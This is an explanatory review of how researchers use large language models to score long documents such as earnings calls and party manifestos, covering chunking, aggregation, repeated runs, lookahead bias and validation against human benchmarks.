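# How reliable are large language models at scoring long texts for research? Chunking, aggregation and repeated queries

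## What does it mean to measure a text with a language model?

Text scoring with large language models turns documents into numbers. A large language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learns from very large collections of writing and produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The researcher gives the model a document and a question about it, such as how much a company plans to expand its investment, and the model returns a score. Scoring thousands of documents this way gives the researcher a variable to use in a regression. The method has spread quickly in economics, accounting and political science. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) lists studies that used it to measure the complexity of a business from the footnotes of its annual report, the geopolitical risk in newspaper articles, the policy stance of central banks and managers'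 plans for their own firms.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, describe measurement as a function m that maps something complex, X, to something simple enough to analyze, m(X). Here X is a text of several thousand words and m(X) is one number. The function is meant to discard nearly everything in the text, and a score is good if it keeps the features that the research question needs. Because X is so rich, many different functions could plausibly measure the same property, and they can support different conclusions. A long document allows even more functions, because the researcher must also decide how to split the text and combine the results.

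### The scoring pipeline

Measurement starts with a *construct*, the property that the score should capture, such as planned investment or a party's left-right position. Neither can be counted directly in the text, so the researcher has to write down what qualifies. For planned investment, the researcher must decide whether to include acquisitions, or a factory that the firm announced last year and merely mentions again. In Dell and Rambachan's example, a measure of trust should capture the kind of trust that matters for the study, and should not simply track income or the quality of institutions, which tend to be correlated with trust.

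The researcher then puts the definition into a *prompt*, the text sent to the model. Boustanifar and Mansouri used prompts with the usual parts to score earnings calls, the conference calls in which a company's managers discuss results with analysts. Each prompt tells the model to act as an analyst and use only the supplied text, defines the construct (sentiment, for example, is how positive or negative the text is overall), sets a numerical scale such as −1 to +1, and specifies the format of the answer.

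In *single-prompt scoring*, the researcher gives the model a whole long document at once and asks for one score. The alternative is to split the document into consecutive parts, called *chunks*, and send them one at a time. A chunk can be anything from a sentence to a block of several thousand words.

Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts a token at about 3.5 English characters. For Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. The University of Virginia's teaching material on language models counts both input and output towards that limit.

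A *run* is one complete scoring of a text. Repeated runs with the same text, prompt and model can give different scores, because the model generates its answer by drawing each token at random according to a set of probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. Suppose, to simplify, that the model gives the answer 0.4 a probability of 60 percent and the answer 0.5 a probability of 40 percent. At temperature 1, the runs divide in roughly those proportions. At a temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so at temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 69 and 31 percent. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely answer approaches 100 percent.

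Boustanifar and Mansouri set the temperature to 0, as is common in this kind of work, but Anthropic warns that the same input can produce different outputs even then. Some of the strongest models no longer offer this setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature parameter whenever the model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra always does. *Claude Fable 5.1*, AWS's technical description of that model, allows a temperature of 1.0 or none. Researchers therefore have to either use an older or smaller model to set the temperature to 0, or accept some variation between runs of the strongest models and average the results.

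A study needs to report the exact version of the model as carefully as its settings. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that requests to "gpt-4" would switch to a newer version two weeks later, and acknowledged that some tasks may get worse from one version to the next. Researchers could avoid the switch by requesting a dated version, but only until OpenAI retired it. If a study reports only "GPT-4", readers can't tell which version scored the texts, and once OpenAI retires that version, nobody can rerun the study exactly.

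Next the researcher records the model's number, which for a single chunk is the *chunk score*. Boustanifar and Mansouri also had each model return its confidence and a short written justification, but the score becomes the variable. Chunks that don't discuss the construct are a problem because the average depends on how the researcher counts them. If one chunk in ten discusses investment and scores +0.6, the average is 0.06 when the other nine count as zeros and 0.6 when they count as missing.

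An *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns the chunk scores into a *document score*, the single number for the whole text. The mean of the chunk scores s₁, s₂, …, s_K is their sum divided by K. The *extreme-chunk rule* gives the document the signed score of the chunk furthest from zero. Suppose a call has four chunks that score +0.5, 0, +0.1 and −0.8. The mean is −0.05, which would suggest that the firm has no clear plans either way. Under the extreme-chunk rule the score is −0.8, and the firm appears to be making deep cuts.

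Finally, the researcher uses the document score in the analysis. Boustanifar and Mansouri, for example, related each of their scores to how the company's share price moved around the announcement. The variable now looks as reliable as a figure from the balance sheet, and the regression output doesn't show how it was produced.

### Stable and wrong

Suppose a researcher wants to know how managers see the coming year. In one earnings call, they talk at length about a record quarter and then mention, in two sentences, that new orders have dried up. The model scores the call +0.7, and gives the same score in nine more runs. Careful human readers, applying the same definition, settle on −0.4 because the good news was all about the past.

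That score has high *reliability*, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that should not matter. It has low *validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the construct. One line of algebra shows why more runs would not have helped. The score in run r is

s_r = θ + b + e_r

where θ is the value that a correct application of the definition would give, b is *systematic error*, which recurs in every run of the same model and prompt, and e_r is *random error*, which differs from run to run. If the random errors are independent, averaging n runs divides their typical size by the square root of n, so that 16 runs shrink a random error of 0.2 to 0.05. The systematic error stays where it was. In the example it is 1.1, more than half the length of the scale, and no amount of repetition would reveal it.

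Researchers can disagree about which conditions should not matter. The time at which the program was run clearly should not affect a score, but the choice of model is a less obvious case. Boustanifar and Mansouri think it should not matter either. They treat agreement between models as a question of reliability, and reliability as logically prior to validity, because one has to ask whether different models produce the same measure from the same text before asking whether that measure is correct. A critic could reply that one model may be better than another, in which case disagreement with the worse model does not count against the better one. They answer that disagreement shows the variable to depend on a choice that researchers rarely justify, whichever model comes closest to the truth. That seems right, but it gives the researcher no way to pick the better model.

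Agreement between models does not guarantee that their scores are correct. Dell and Rambachan point out that different models share much of their training data, design and training methods, so they can make the same mistakes. For example, ten models would agree perfectly if they all mistook a description of strong results last quarter for optimism about next year.

Evidence of validity must therefore come from elsewhere. A *benchmark* is an outside measure of the construct, such as expert ratings or survey answers, with which the researcher compares the scores. A *validation sample* is a subset of the texts for which the researcher also collects trusted human measurements. Dell and Rambachan would also accept other trusted measurements, such as administrative records. In their view, such a sample has the advantage of resting on a criterion people can state and debate, whereas nobody can inspect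 the rule a model applies. They also distinguish two kinds of failure. A score lacks construct validity when the definition captures the wrong thing, as when "investment" includes share buybacks in a study of factory building. It lacks observational validity when the procedure misapplies a sound definition, as happened with the call above. A validation sample coded under the flawed definition would reveal only the second kind of failure.

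### What researchers used before

Before language models, researchers mostly counted words or hired people to read the texts. To count words, a researcher compiles a list of positive and negative terms, also called a dictionary. The score might be the share of positive words minus the share of negative ones. In finance, the list that Loughran and McDonald published in 2011 remains a standard reference. Word lists are cheap and easy to inspect, and the same list always gives the same count for the same text. But counting ignores how words combine in a sentence. "We expect losses" and "we no longer expect losses" each contain one negative word. A manager who says that the new plant will have to wait has announced a cut in investment using words that a negative list is unlikely to contain.

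Trained human coders, who read each text and apply written instructions, can handle such remarks, but they are slow. *QualiGPT* (2023), which introduced a ChatGPT-based coding tool, described manual coding as laborious and hard to keep consistent. Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task, are cheaper but usually have less training and less knowledge of the subject. As a result, according to *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), social science has abundant speeches, court opinions and interviews, but usable quantitative data are scarce and expensive to code.

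A researcher can give a language model a definition in ordinary language, as with a human coder, and the model applies it at a speed closer to that of a word count. Boustanifar and Mansouri's sample holds 1,946 calls, with about 3,900 words of managers' answers in each, or roughly 9.5 to 12.7 million tokens by Google's conversion. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends its smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, for classification, at prices from $0.10 per million input tokens. Scoring the whole sample once for one construct would cost about a dollar, plus a little more for the instructions and the model's answers. With Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive current model, the input would cost $75 to $100. OpenAI has released a free toolkit, GABRIEL, for turning qualitative data into numbers. Dell and Rambachan caution that, although the scoring itself is cheap, the researcher may still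 have to pay for good training data and a customized model where an off-the-shelf model is not accurate enough.

Boustanifar and Mansouri compared the combined scores of seven language models with established dictionary measures of the same constructs. The correlation was only about 0.3 for sentiment and for political risk, and it never rose much above 0.55. These low correlations show that the change of method produced a different variable rather than a refinement of the old word counts. Boustanifar and Mansouri rightly do not treat the dictionaries as the truth, so a benchmark is needed to decide whether the new variable is better.

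### From necessity to choice

Researchers began splitting documents when they had no alternative. In June 2023 the standard version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT for most users, had a context window of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 2,400 to 3,200 words, which had to hold the instructions and the answer as well as the text. The managers' answers from an average call in Boustanifar and Mansouri's sample would have been too long. That month OpenAI introduced a version with a 16,000-token window, enough by its own estimate for about 20 pages, at twice the price per token. One version of GPT-4 had a longer window, but OpenAI was still admitting users to GPT-4 from a waiting list.

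The limits have since grown about 250-fold. Anthropic lists a window of 1 million tokens for all four of its current models, including the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* page gives an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for that earlier model, and AI Toolbox (2026), an independent website, reports a window of the same size for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens are roughly 2,500 pages. A party manifesto of 100,000 words, far longer than any earnings call, would take up about a sixth of a million-token window.

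Some projects still have to split their texts. A decade of parliamentary debates is too long for any of these context windows, and several older Claude models still on Anthropic's list are limited to 200,000 tokens. But researchers now need a reason to split a single speech, call or manifesto. There may be good reasons, because even when the whole text fits, only experiments can show whether a model gives the same weight to page 3 and page 300.

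### The choices behind one number

How a text is split determines which sentences the model processes together. For example, "We will cut that by half" is informative only if the chunk also contains what "that" refers to. The aggregation rule determines whether the score reflects the bulk of the document or its bluntest passage. The number of runs determines how much random error remains in the score. The model, prompt wording and rating scale affect the systematic error, which additional runs don't remove.

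A researcher choosing among three chunk sizes, three aggregation rules, one run or ten, three models, four prompt wordings and two scales could produce 432 scores for the same document, each defensible on its face. Dell and Rambachan compare the situation to the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists estimate thousands or even millions of regressions instead of a handful, and the profession had to work out what made any one of them credible. With language models, the search shifts from the regression to the variable that goes into it, and a researcher can try measure after measure until one gives a significant result. Boustanifar and Mansouri observe that most applications use the output of a single model as the measure.

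## What did the ChatGPT investment score study do and check?

Jha, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, used GPT-3.5 to turn the earnings calls of American companies into a measure of how much managers planned to invest. They checked their method by changing the aggregation rule, running the model a second time, trying another model with much shorter chunks, and comparing the scores with finance chiefs' survey answers. Other researchers have since repeated the design. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what current language models can do, but the checks are still relevant. The numbers below come from the February 2025 revision.

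### Building the score

Jha and colleagues started with 160,195 transcripts and kept the 74,429 calls, from 2006 to 2020, that they could match with complete financial data. A typical call was about 8,000 words long. They cut each call into chunks of fewer than 2,500 words, usually three or four per call, to fit GPT-3.5's small context window. They considered GPT-4 too expensive for the whole collection.

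Jha and colleagues gave the model each chunk with the same prompt. They told it to act as a finance expert, use only the supplied text, and say how the firm planned to change its capital spending (money for buildings, equipment and the like) over the next year. The options, in order, were increase substantially, increase, no change, decrease, and decrease substantially. The model had to add a one-sentence explanation, or answer "no information is provided" if the chunk held nothing relevant. The researchers scored the five options as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, scored "no information" as 0, and took the mean of the chunk scores.

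About 76 percent of the chunks scored zero, 11 percent scored as an increase and 10.8 percent as a decrease. Substantial changes made up little more than 2 percent. A zero could mean that the firm expected flat spending or that the chunk was about something else, and Jha and colleagues suspect mostly the latter. The averaged score therefore depends partly on how much of the call is about investment. If a manager announces higher spending in one chunk of four and discusses other things in the rest, the call scores 0.125, but it would score 0.5 if the manager returned to the same plan in every chunk. The top quarter of calls starts at 0.12, about the score that a single "increase" in four chunks produces.

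The main test was whether the score predicts what companies went on to spend:

investment(i, t+2) = β × score(i, t) + controls + α_i + α_t + ε

Investment here is capital spending as a percentage of the firm's assets. The call about quarter t usually takes place during quarter t+1, so t+2 is the first full quarter after it. The firm constants α_i make the regression compare each firm with itself at other times, and the quarter constants α_t remove effects common to all firms in a quarter. The controls include Tobin's q, roughly a firm's market value divided by its capital, which in textbook theory already summarizes its investment opportunities.

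With all controls, β is 0.477, so a rise of one standard deviation in the score (0.184) is associated with 0.088 percentage points more spending, against an average of 1.15 percent of assets per quarter. The effect is small, but the sample is large enough to leave little doubt that it exists. The score still predicted spending nine quarters after the call.

### The mean against the extreme chunk

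To check the aggregation rule, Jha and colleagues built an alternative score with the extreme-chunk rule, reasoning that the most salient thing a manager said should define the call. A call got 0 if its two most extreme chunk scores were equal in size and opposite in sign. They then reran the same four regressions.

The raw coefficients of the two scores are not comparable because the alternative score varies more (its standard deviation is 0.328). The table therefore also shows how many standard deviations investment changes when each score rises by one standard deviation. Jha and colleagues report the largest and smallest of these effects, and the others are calculated from the coefficients they report.

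| Controls, besides firm and quarter | Mean: coefficient | Mean: effect | Extreme chunk: coefficient | Extreme chunk: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.682 | 0.079 | 0.222 | 0.046 |
| Tobin's q | 0.581 | 0.067 | 0.196 | 0.040 |
| Past investment, cash flow, debt, size | 0.505 | 0.058 | 0.174 | 0.036 |
| All of these | 0.477 | 0.055 | 0.167 | 0.034 |

Every coefficient is significant at the 1 percent level, but in every row the effect under the alternative rule is only about 60 percent as large as under the mean.

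Jha and colleagues conclude that the way they combine chunks "does not make any material difference". That is fair as a claim that the score predicts investment at all, but hard to accept for the strength of the prediction, since the effect shrinks by two fifths when the rule changes, enough to alter most readers' view of its importance. They also write that their results for stock returns survive the change of rule, but the table they cite covers only investment. Other decisions moved the estimate just as far, though. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, Yang's summary of an earlier version with nearly the same number of calls, puts the effect under the mean at 0.034, while the revised paper puts it at 0.055.

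It is also unclear which rule the study actually tested. The alternative score has a reported mean of 0.245, compared with 0.014 for the averaged score. Increases and decreases were almost equally common among the chunks, so signed extremes should largely cancel out. A rough calculation from the published chunk shares, treating the chunks of a call as independent, gives a mean near 0.05 and a standard deviation above 0.4 under the extreme-chunk rule. Using the highest chunk score in each call instead, the same calculation gives a mean of 0.20 to 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.3, much closer to the reported figures.

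The paper's wording allows either reading, because it first describes the rule as taking "the largest value" among the chunks and then specifies the largest absolute value. An error in the summary table alone would not affect the regressions. But if the regressions used the highest score, the variable missed most planned cuts, because a call with chunks at −1, 0 and 0 would score 0. The weaker association would then be little evidence about the extreme-chunk rule. Only the original data could settle which score was used, and even then one regression could not establish which rule suits which construct.

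### A second run

Jha and colleagues also scored a 10 percent subsample twice. They report a 98.68 percent correlation between the two sets of document scores and similar regression results from both.

By the earlier formula, random error accounted for only about 1.3 percent of the variance in the scores. If scores in the subsample varied as much as those in the full sample, and every disagreement was one chunk moving one step on the scale, a correlation of 98.68 percent would mean that the score changed between runs for roughly 3 to 6 percent of calls. That is very stable, but the paper doesn't report the temperature setting, and a low temperature would make the stability less surprising.

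Most of the chunks were probably easy to score consistently, though. If three quarters of them score zero, and most of those never mention capital spending, then the model mainly has to recognize in both runs that the subject is absent. It is harder to judge whether a hedged remark about next year's budget counts as "increase" or "no change". The correlation of document scores mixes the easy and hard cases, so it would have been more informative to report how often the model repeated its answer on chunks with a nonzero score in at least one run.

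Both runs also used the same model, prompt and chunk boundaries, so their agreement is no evidence against systematic error. A second run with the same model also cannot show how much the scores depend on the choice of model. Boustanifar and Mansouri found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the scores of their seven models.

### Another model with shorter chunks

One comparison in the study seems to bear on chunk size. Jha and colleagues scored the same calls with RoBERTa, a smaller language model that Facebook released in 2019. RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at a time, so they split the calls into chunks of 300 words, about 27 for a typical call. They trained the model further on a public set of yes-or-no questions, asked it, for each chunk, whether the firm planned to increase its capital spending, and averaged the results.

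The RoBERTa score also predicted investment, with a coefficient of 1.321. In a regression that included both scores, a one-standard-deviation rise in the RoBERTa score was associated with 0.039 standard deviations more investment, compared with 0.051 for the GPT-3.5 score. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more advanced models extract more information.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and RoBERTa can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of chunk size. RoBERTa received about an eighth as much text at a time, so it more often lacked the context that a remark depended on. It also answered a different question, which covered only increases. The RoBERTa scores averaged 0.220, with a standard deviation of 0.064, while the GPT-3.5 scores centered on zero and varied almost three times as much. Isolating the effect of chunk size would require giving the same model the same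 question twice, once with 300-word chunks and once with 2,500-word chunks. Jha and colleagues didn't need to do this because they were comparing models, so their study doesn't test chunk size.

### What finance chiefs said

The most direct evidence of validity comes from the Duke CFO Survey, in which chief financial officers state the percentage change they expect in their company's capital spending over the next 12 months. The question in the prompt is almost the same. Jha and colleagues matched 1,338 calls in their sample with an answer from the same company.

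They sorted these calls into five groups by score. The average change in capital spending that the finance chiefs expected rose from group to group, as it should if the score measures planned investment. It ranged from a cut of 8.9 percent in the lowest group, with scores below −0.2, to an increase of 11.2 percent in the highest, with scores above 0.2.

The match for individual companies was much looser. A regression of the survey answers on the scores has an R-squared of 1.4 percent, or a correlation of about 0.12. The relationship is statistically clear, but the correlation is low. *AI Can Discover Corporate Policy Changes in Earnings Calls*, an article from Chicago Booth, one author's business school, nevertheless describes the scores and the survey answers as "highly correlated".

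The two results are consistent because averaging within groups hides the variation among individual companies. The paper's figures imply that individual survey answers had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. The averages of the lowest and highest groups, each covering about 140 companies, differ by only about 20 points. Half of the matched calls scored exactly zero, so those firms had the same score whether they planned a large expansion or none.

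A low R-squared does not prove that the scores are bad, because the survey has errors too. Percentage changes can be extreme for a firm that spends little. For example, going from one million dollars to two is a rise of 100 percent. Managers may also keep quiet on the call about plans that they disclose in a confidential survey. The data can't be used to work out how much of the mismatch comes from the score and how much from the survey. The data support using the score to compare large groups of firms, but give little reason to trust it for any single firm. The same survey gave similar results for two related scores, with an R-squared of 2.3 percent for planned dividends and 0.7 percent for planned hiring.

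### Trends and explanations

The average score across all firms fell in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and again in 2020, and recovered each time. The scores by industry also look plausible. Retail and wholesale had the lowest scores in the financial crisis, and transport and energy had the lowest in 2020, while scores for software and biotech held up during the pandemic.

This is reassuring, but it is a weak test. An average over thousands of calls cancels out most errors in individual scores. A measure of general sentiment would also have fallen in both crises, so the pattern can't show that the model responded to investment plans in particular. Jha and colleagues address this in another test by adding a word-list measure of the call's sentiment to the main regression. The coefficient on the score barely changes, from 0.477 to 0.485. The score is therefore more than a count of positive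 words, but it may still partly reflect general optimism, because a language model can pick up optimism that a word list misses.

They also read the model's explanations for a random sample of calls and found that fewer than 1 percent failed to match the chosen option. This check would catch a model that picks "increase" and then explains that the firm is cutting back, but not one that misreads the text. The prompt asked for the choice before the explanation, and a language model writes each part of its answer to follow from what it has already written, so it can easily produce a fluent explanation for a mistaken choice. A better check would have people score the chunks themselves, without seeing the model's answer.

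One of the four passages the paper prints as examples of the top score begins "We invested $3.1 billion in capital expenditures", which reports past spending, though the same sentence mentions a plan for accelerated investment. "Revenue growth" and "growth opportunity" are among the most common phrases in the explanations for top-scoring chunks. Growing firms tend to invest more, so a model that scored growth instead of investment plans would still predict capital spending quite well.

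### Could the model have remembered the outcome?

GPT-3.5 was trained on text written up to September 2021, and every call in the main sample is older than that. When the model scored a company's call from 2015, its training data might therefore have included news of what the company spent in 2016. If the model used that news, the score would predict investment for a reason unrelated to the call's content. Jha and colleagues tried two ways around this problem.

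In one check, they scored calls from the last quarter of 2021 to the end of 2022, after the model's training data ended. The score still predicted investment, with a coefficient of 0.724 with all controls included. This is larger than the coefficient for the main sample, but the two aren't comparable. The text describes this regression as including a constant for each firm, whereas the table has constants for industries. Without firm constants, the regression also picks up lasting differences between firms, such as some companies always investing heavily and always talking about it. The check shows that memory can't fully explain the result, but not how much memory contributed in the main sample.

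The other way was to hide who was speaking, so Jha and colleagues replaced dates and the names of firms, people and products with "###" in a random tenth of the calls. When the model scored these calls again, the coefficient was 0.224. The researchers attribute most of the drop from 0.477 to the smaller sample, since the original scores gave 0.323 for the same calls. That is correct, but the coefficient still fell by about 30 percent with masking, from 0.323 to 0.224.

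That 30 percent may overstate the role of memory, because masking also removes names and numbers that help the model interpret what it reads. News that a firm will lay off 10,000 people, for example, means something different at a failing retailer than at a profitable technology company. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) masked calls that took place after the scoring model's training data ended, so the model had no outcome to remember. The masked text still predicted worse than the original, both for credit downgrades, their main case, and for capital spending. Masking can also fail to hide the firm. After Wu and colleagues masked their transcripts with the most capable version of a standard name-finding program, GPT-4o-mini could still name 67 percent of the companies. Jha and colleagues had used a smaller version of the same program (Baozhong Yang co-wrote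 both papers). A result that still holds after masking therefore doesn't rule out memory.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured memory more directly. They repeated the investment study with Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download, partly because OpenAI has changed or withdrawn ChatGPT 3.5. They had the model score the calls. Separately, they gave it only a company's name and a quarter, and asked whether the company's capital spending had gone up or down. They measured memory as the probability that the model gave an answer instead of replying "unknown".

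For most companies and quarters, that probability was close to zero. The investment score predicted spending better where the probability was higher. A one-standard-deviation rise in the probability strengthened the link between score and spending by about 12 percent, though this estimate was barely statistically significant. The score still predicted spending, with a coefficient of 0.230, for calls whose outcomes came after Llama's training data ended. So memory seems to have helped a little, at least in this model, with most of the predictive power coming from the text.

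Gao and colleagues gave their model only the first 1,000 words of each call. In a regression with a constant for each firm and each quarter and no other controls, their coefficient of 0.547 equals about 0.07 standard deviations of investment per standard deviation of the score. Jha and colleagues scored the whole call and got 0.079 in the same kind of regression. The comparison is imperfect because the models and data differ, but a model given about an eighth of a typical call predicted investment nearly as well as one that scored all of it. Predictive power is therefore a poor guide to how much of a document the model needs to be given.

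## Should the model read the whole document, its parts or a summary?

A researcher can have the model score every sentence and average the results, score the whole document in one prompt, or summarize what the document says about a topic and score the summary. Each method can lose information. Suppose a party deals with immigration in three sentences in the middle of a 100-page manifesto: "Five years ago we promised to open the border to anyone with a job offer. Times have changed. We will not renew that promise."

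A model that scores one sentence at a time will probably rate the first as welcoming. It can't interpret the other two well because neither mentions immigration, so the party's average falls on the wrong side of the scale. With single-prompt scoring, the model gets all three sentences together, but it may overlook them among 100 pages on other subjects, or guess the answer from the party's general outlook. A summary might reduce them to "the party has reviewed its earlier position on labor migration", which is accurate but doesn't show which way the position changed.

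Two teams of political scientists have tested these methods on party manifestos, and they ended up using different ones.

### One sentence at a time

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024; published in *Political Analysis* in 2025) scored single sentences. Their prompt told the model that it would receive a sentence from a party manifesto and asked where the sentence stood on economic policy, from 0 ("Extremely left") to 100 ("Extremely right"). The model had to return only the score, or "NA" if the sentence did not refer to economic policy. They set the temperature to 0 and averaged the numerical answers to get the document score. This excluded sentences marked "NA", whereas Jha and colleagues had counted chunks without relevant information as zeros.

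The 18 manifestos came from the three main British parties at six elections. Le Mens and Gallego compared the models' scores with the work of political scientists who had coded the same sentences by hand. They also scored 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies, in ten languages, and compared the results with crowd workers' coding of the translations. For 98 US senators, they averaged the scores of 100 tweets each and compared the averages with the senators' voting records. They also compared the scores of 899 single tweets with the ratings of about 20 people per tweet. The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with each kind of benchmark.

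Such figures partly reflect how easy it is to tell parties apart. For the single tweets, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.92 overall, but only 0.68 among Democrats and 0.66 among Republicans. GPT-4o also answered "NA" for 342 of the 899 tweets, which seems reasonable because the human raters had often found no political content in those tweets either.

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the manifesto and speech tests this autumn with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download. They also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The table shows the correlations with the human benchmarks.

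| Model, scoring sentence by sentence | Manifestos: economic policy | Manifestos: social policy | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (published result) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.905 |
| JEV | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

On the manifestos, the newer models had almost no room to improve. An average manifesto has about 1,000 sentences, so even a mediocre model can produce an accurate average if its mistakes cancel out. The speeches average only 12 sentences, and the models differ more on them. A sentence from a debate can also be hard to interpret alone, which is why Le Mens and Gallego included background on the debate in every prompt. Even with that background, JEV found no relevant sentence in one speech, although the whole debate was about the subsidies.

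Scoring a text sentence by sentence used to be slow and fairly expensive, but cost is no longer a reason to avoid it. Scoring all 18,263 manifesto sentences on both policy dimensions would cost about 33 cents at the batch price that Denney and DiGiuseppe report for GPT-6 Luna.

### The whole text in one prompt

In an appendix to their study, Le Mens and Gallego also submitted each whole manifesto in a single prompt. Of their models, only GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and MiXtral 8X22B had a large enough context window. The researchers asked for the same 0 to 100 score, but told the model to identify the parts about economic policy first and compute the score from them.

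The overall correlations were similar to those from sentence scoring for economic policy but lower for social policy. The correlations within each party were also lower, though each is based on only six manifestos. GPT-4 Turbo failed to return a social policy score for two of the manifestos, and Le Mens and Gallego saw the same failure with other long texts and other models.

They suspect that sentence scoring did better because the human coders who produced the benchmark had also worked sentence by sentence. A model that did the same would agree with them more closely, even if the other method measured the party's position equally well. This is plausible, but according to their captions, the graphs of the single-prompt results use expert surveys as the benchmark instead of the sentence coding. If the captions are right, the benchmark changed along with the method, and imitation of the coders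 can't explain the gap.

The setup also put single-prompt scoring at a disadvantage. The prompt asked the model to find the relevant passages first, but it also prohibited explanations, and the program cut off every answer after 20 tokens. Models of that generation did their intermediate work in the text they wrote, so they had no room to list the passages. A current model that reasons before it answers could list them, and might get a better result from the same prompt.

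When Le Mens and Gallego put all 100 of a senator's tweets into one prompt, performance was not significantly worse than with averaging. One possible reason is that a hundred tweets are much shorter than a manifesto, and each makes sense by itself. Another is that the benchmark was how the senators voted, so neither method had the advantage of imitating human coders. A third is that the question was different. The prompt asked where the tweets' author stood, so the model could draw on whatever it knew about a senator it recognized.

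Le Mens and Gallego do not recommend either method in general, and they leave open the question of when single-prompt scoring does worse. That is the right conclusion, because the two tests differ in so many ways.

### Summarizing before scoring

*Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025, accepted by the *American Journal of Political Science*) added a summary stage. The study covers 235 manifestos in 21 languages. Some manifestos are more than 150 pages long but deal with a given issue in a sentence or two.

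GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote an English summary of 300 to 400 words for each manifesto on each of six issues. Each model then scored all three summaries twice, once with examples in the prompt and once without. It placed the summary on a seven-point scale with a detailed description of every point, or answered "NA" if the summary gave no clear position. The document score was the mean of up to 18 scores. The run took three days and cost about $1,100.

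The benchmark was a set of surveys in which country experts rated the parties on the same issues. To see how high a correlation they could expect, Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split the experts at random into two groups and correlated the groups' average ratings. They treat this correlation as an upper bound, but it is a little too low because both groups' averages contain errors. The fourth column shows its square root, which is how strongly an error-free score would correlate with one group's average if the experts' errors are independent.

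| Issue | Model scores and expert surveys | Two groups of experts | Error-free score and experts (calculated) | Share of the 18 scores missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic policy | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 8% |
| Social policy | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 28% |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 31% |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 8% |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 6% |
| Decentralization | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11% |

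On most issues the scores agree with the experts about as well as experts agree with each other, which is impressive for texts in 21 languages. But agreement with the experts can't show that a score is better than theirs. The result therefore doesn't justify the heading above Benoit and colleagues' 2026 summary on the journal's website, which claims that models locate policy positions "Better Than Experts".

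Decentralization is the exception. Almost every manifesto favors giving more power to the regions, while the experts spread the parties across the entire scale. Benoit and colleagues conclude that parties leave unpopular positions out of their manifestos and that experts know about them from other sources. Data from the Manifesto Project, a long-running effort to classify manifestos by hand, sentence by sentence, support this, as they also contain very few statements against decentralization.

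#### What the summary stage adds and loses

Before settling on this design, Benoit and colleagues had the models score 16 complete manifestos in the original languages, without summarizing them first. The models sometimes failed to follow the scoring instructions when a very long manifesto came after them. The researchers therefore repeated the instructions at the end, but the results were still worse than with summaries.

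| Model | "NA" answers with summary | "NA" answers without | Correlation with experts, with summary | Correlation without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 31% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 46% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The increase in "NA" answers is the clearer finding. The same manifestos had received scores when a summary came first, so the models apparently missed passages that were there. The correlations are harder to compare because they exclude the "NA" answers, so each covers a different set of texts. Gemini's correlation hardly changed, but half of its scores were missing.

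Skipping the summary also removed the translation into English, so a model that scored a manifesto directly had to read a long text in Hungarian or Finnish. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of length from that of language. Le Mens and Gallego's manifestos were all in English, and GPT-4o returned a score for every one of them in a single prompt. But they asked about economic and social policy in general, which every manifesto covers at length, whereas a manifesto may have only two sentences on some of the issues in Benoit and colleagues' study.

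Summaries introduce their own errors. At first, Benoit and colleagues asked for a single summary covering all six issues. Decentralization came last on the list, and its part of the summary was often short and sometimes cut off. Changing the order of the issues changed the scores somewhat. More detailed instructions lowered agreement with the experts, perhaps because the models then ignored relevant passages that the instructions didn't mention.

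A summary can also include positions that the manifesto doesn't state. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to note this and then infer a position from the party's general ideology. Claude and Gemini were more likely to only note that the issue was absent. As a result, only 9 percent of the scores from GPT-4o's summaries were missing, compared with 21 percent for Claude's and 16 percent for Gemini's. Researchers can't tell from the final score whether it is based on a stated policy or a guess. Asking for at least 300 words about an issue that gets two sentences, or none, probably encourages such guesses.

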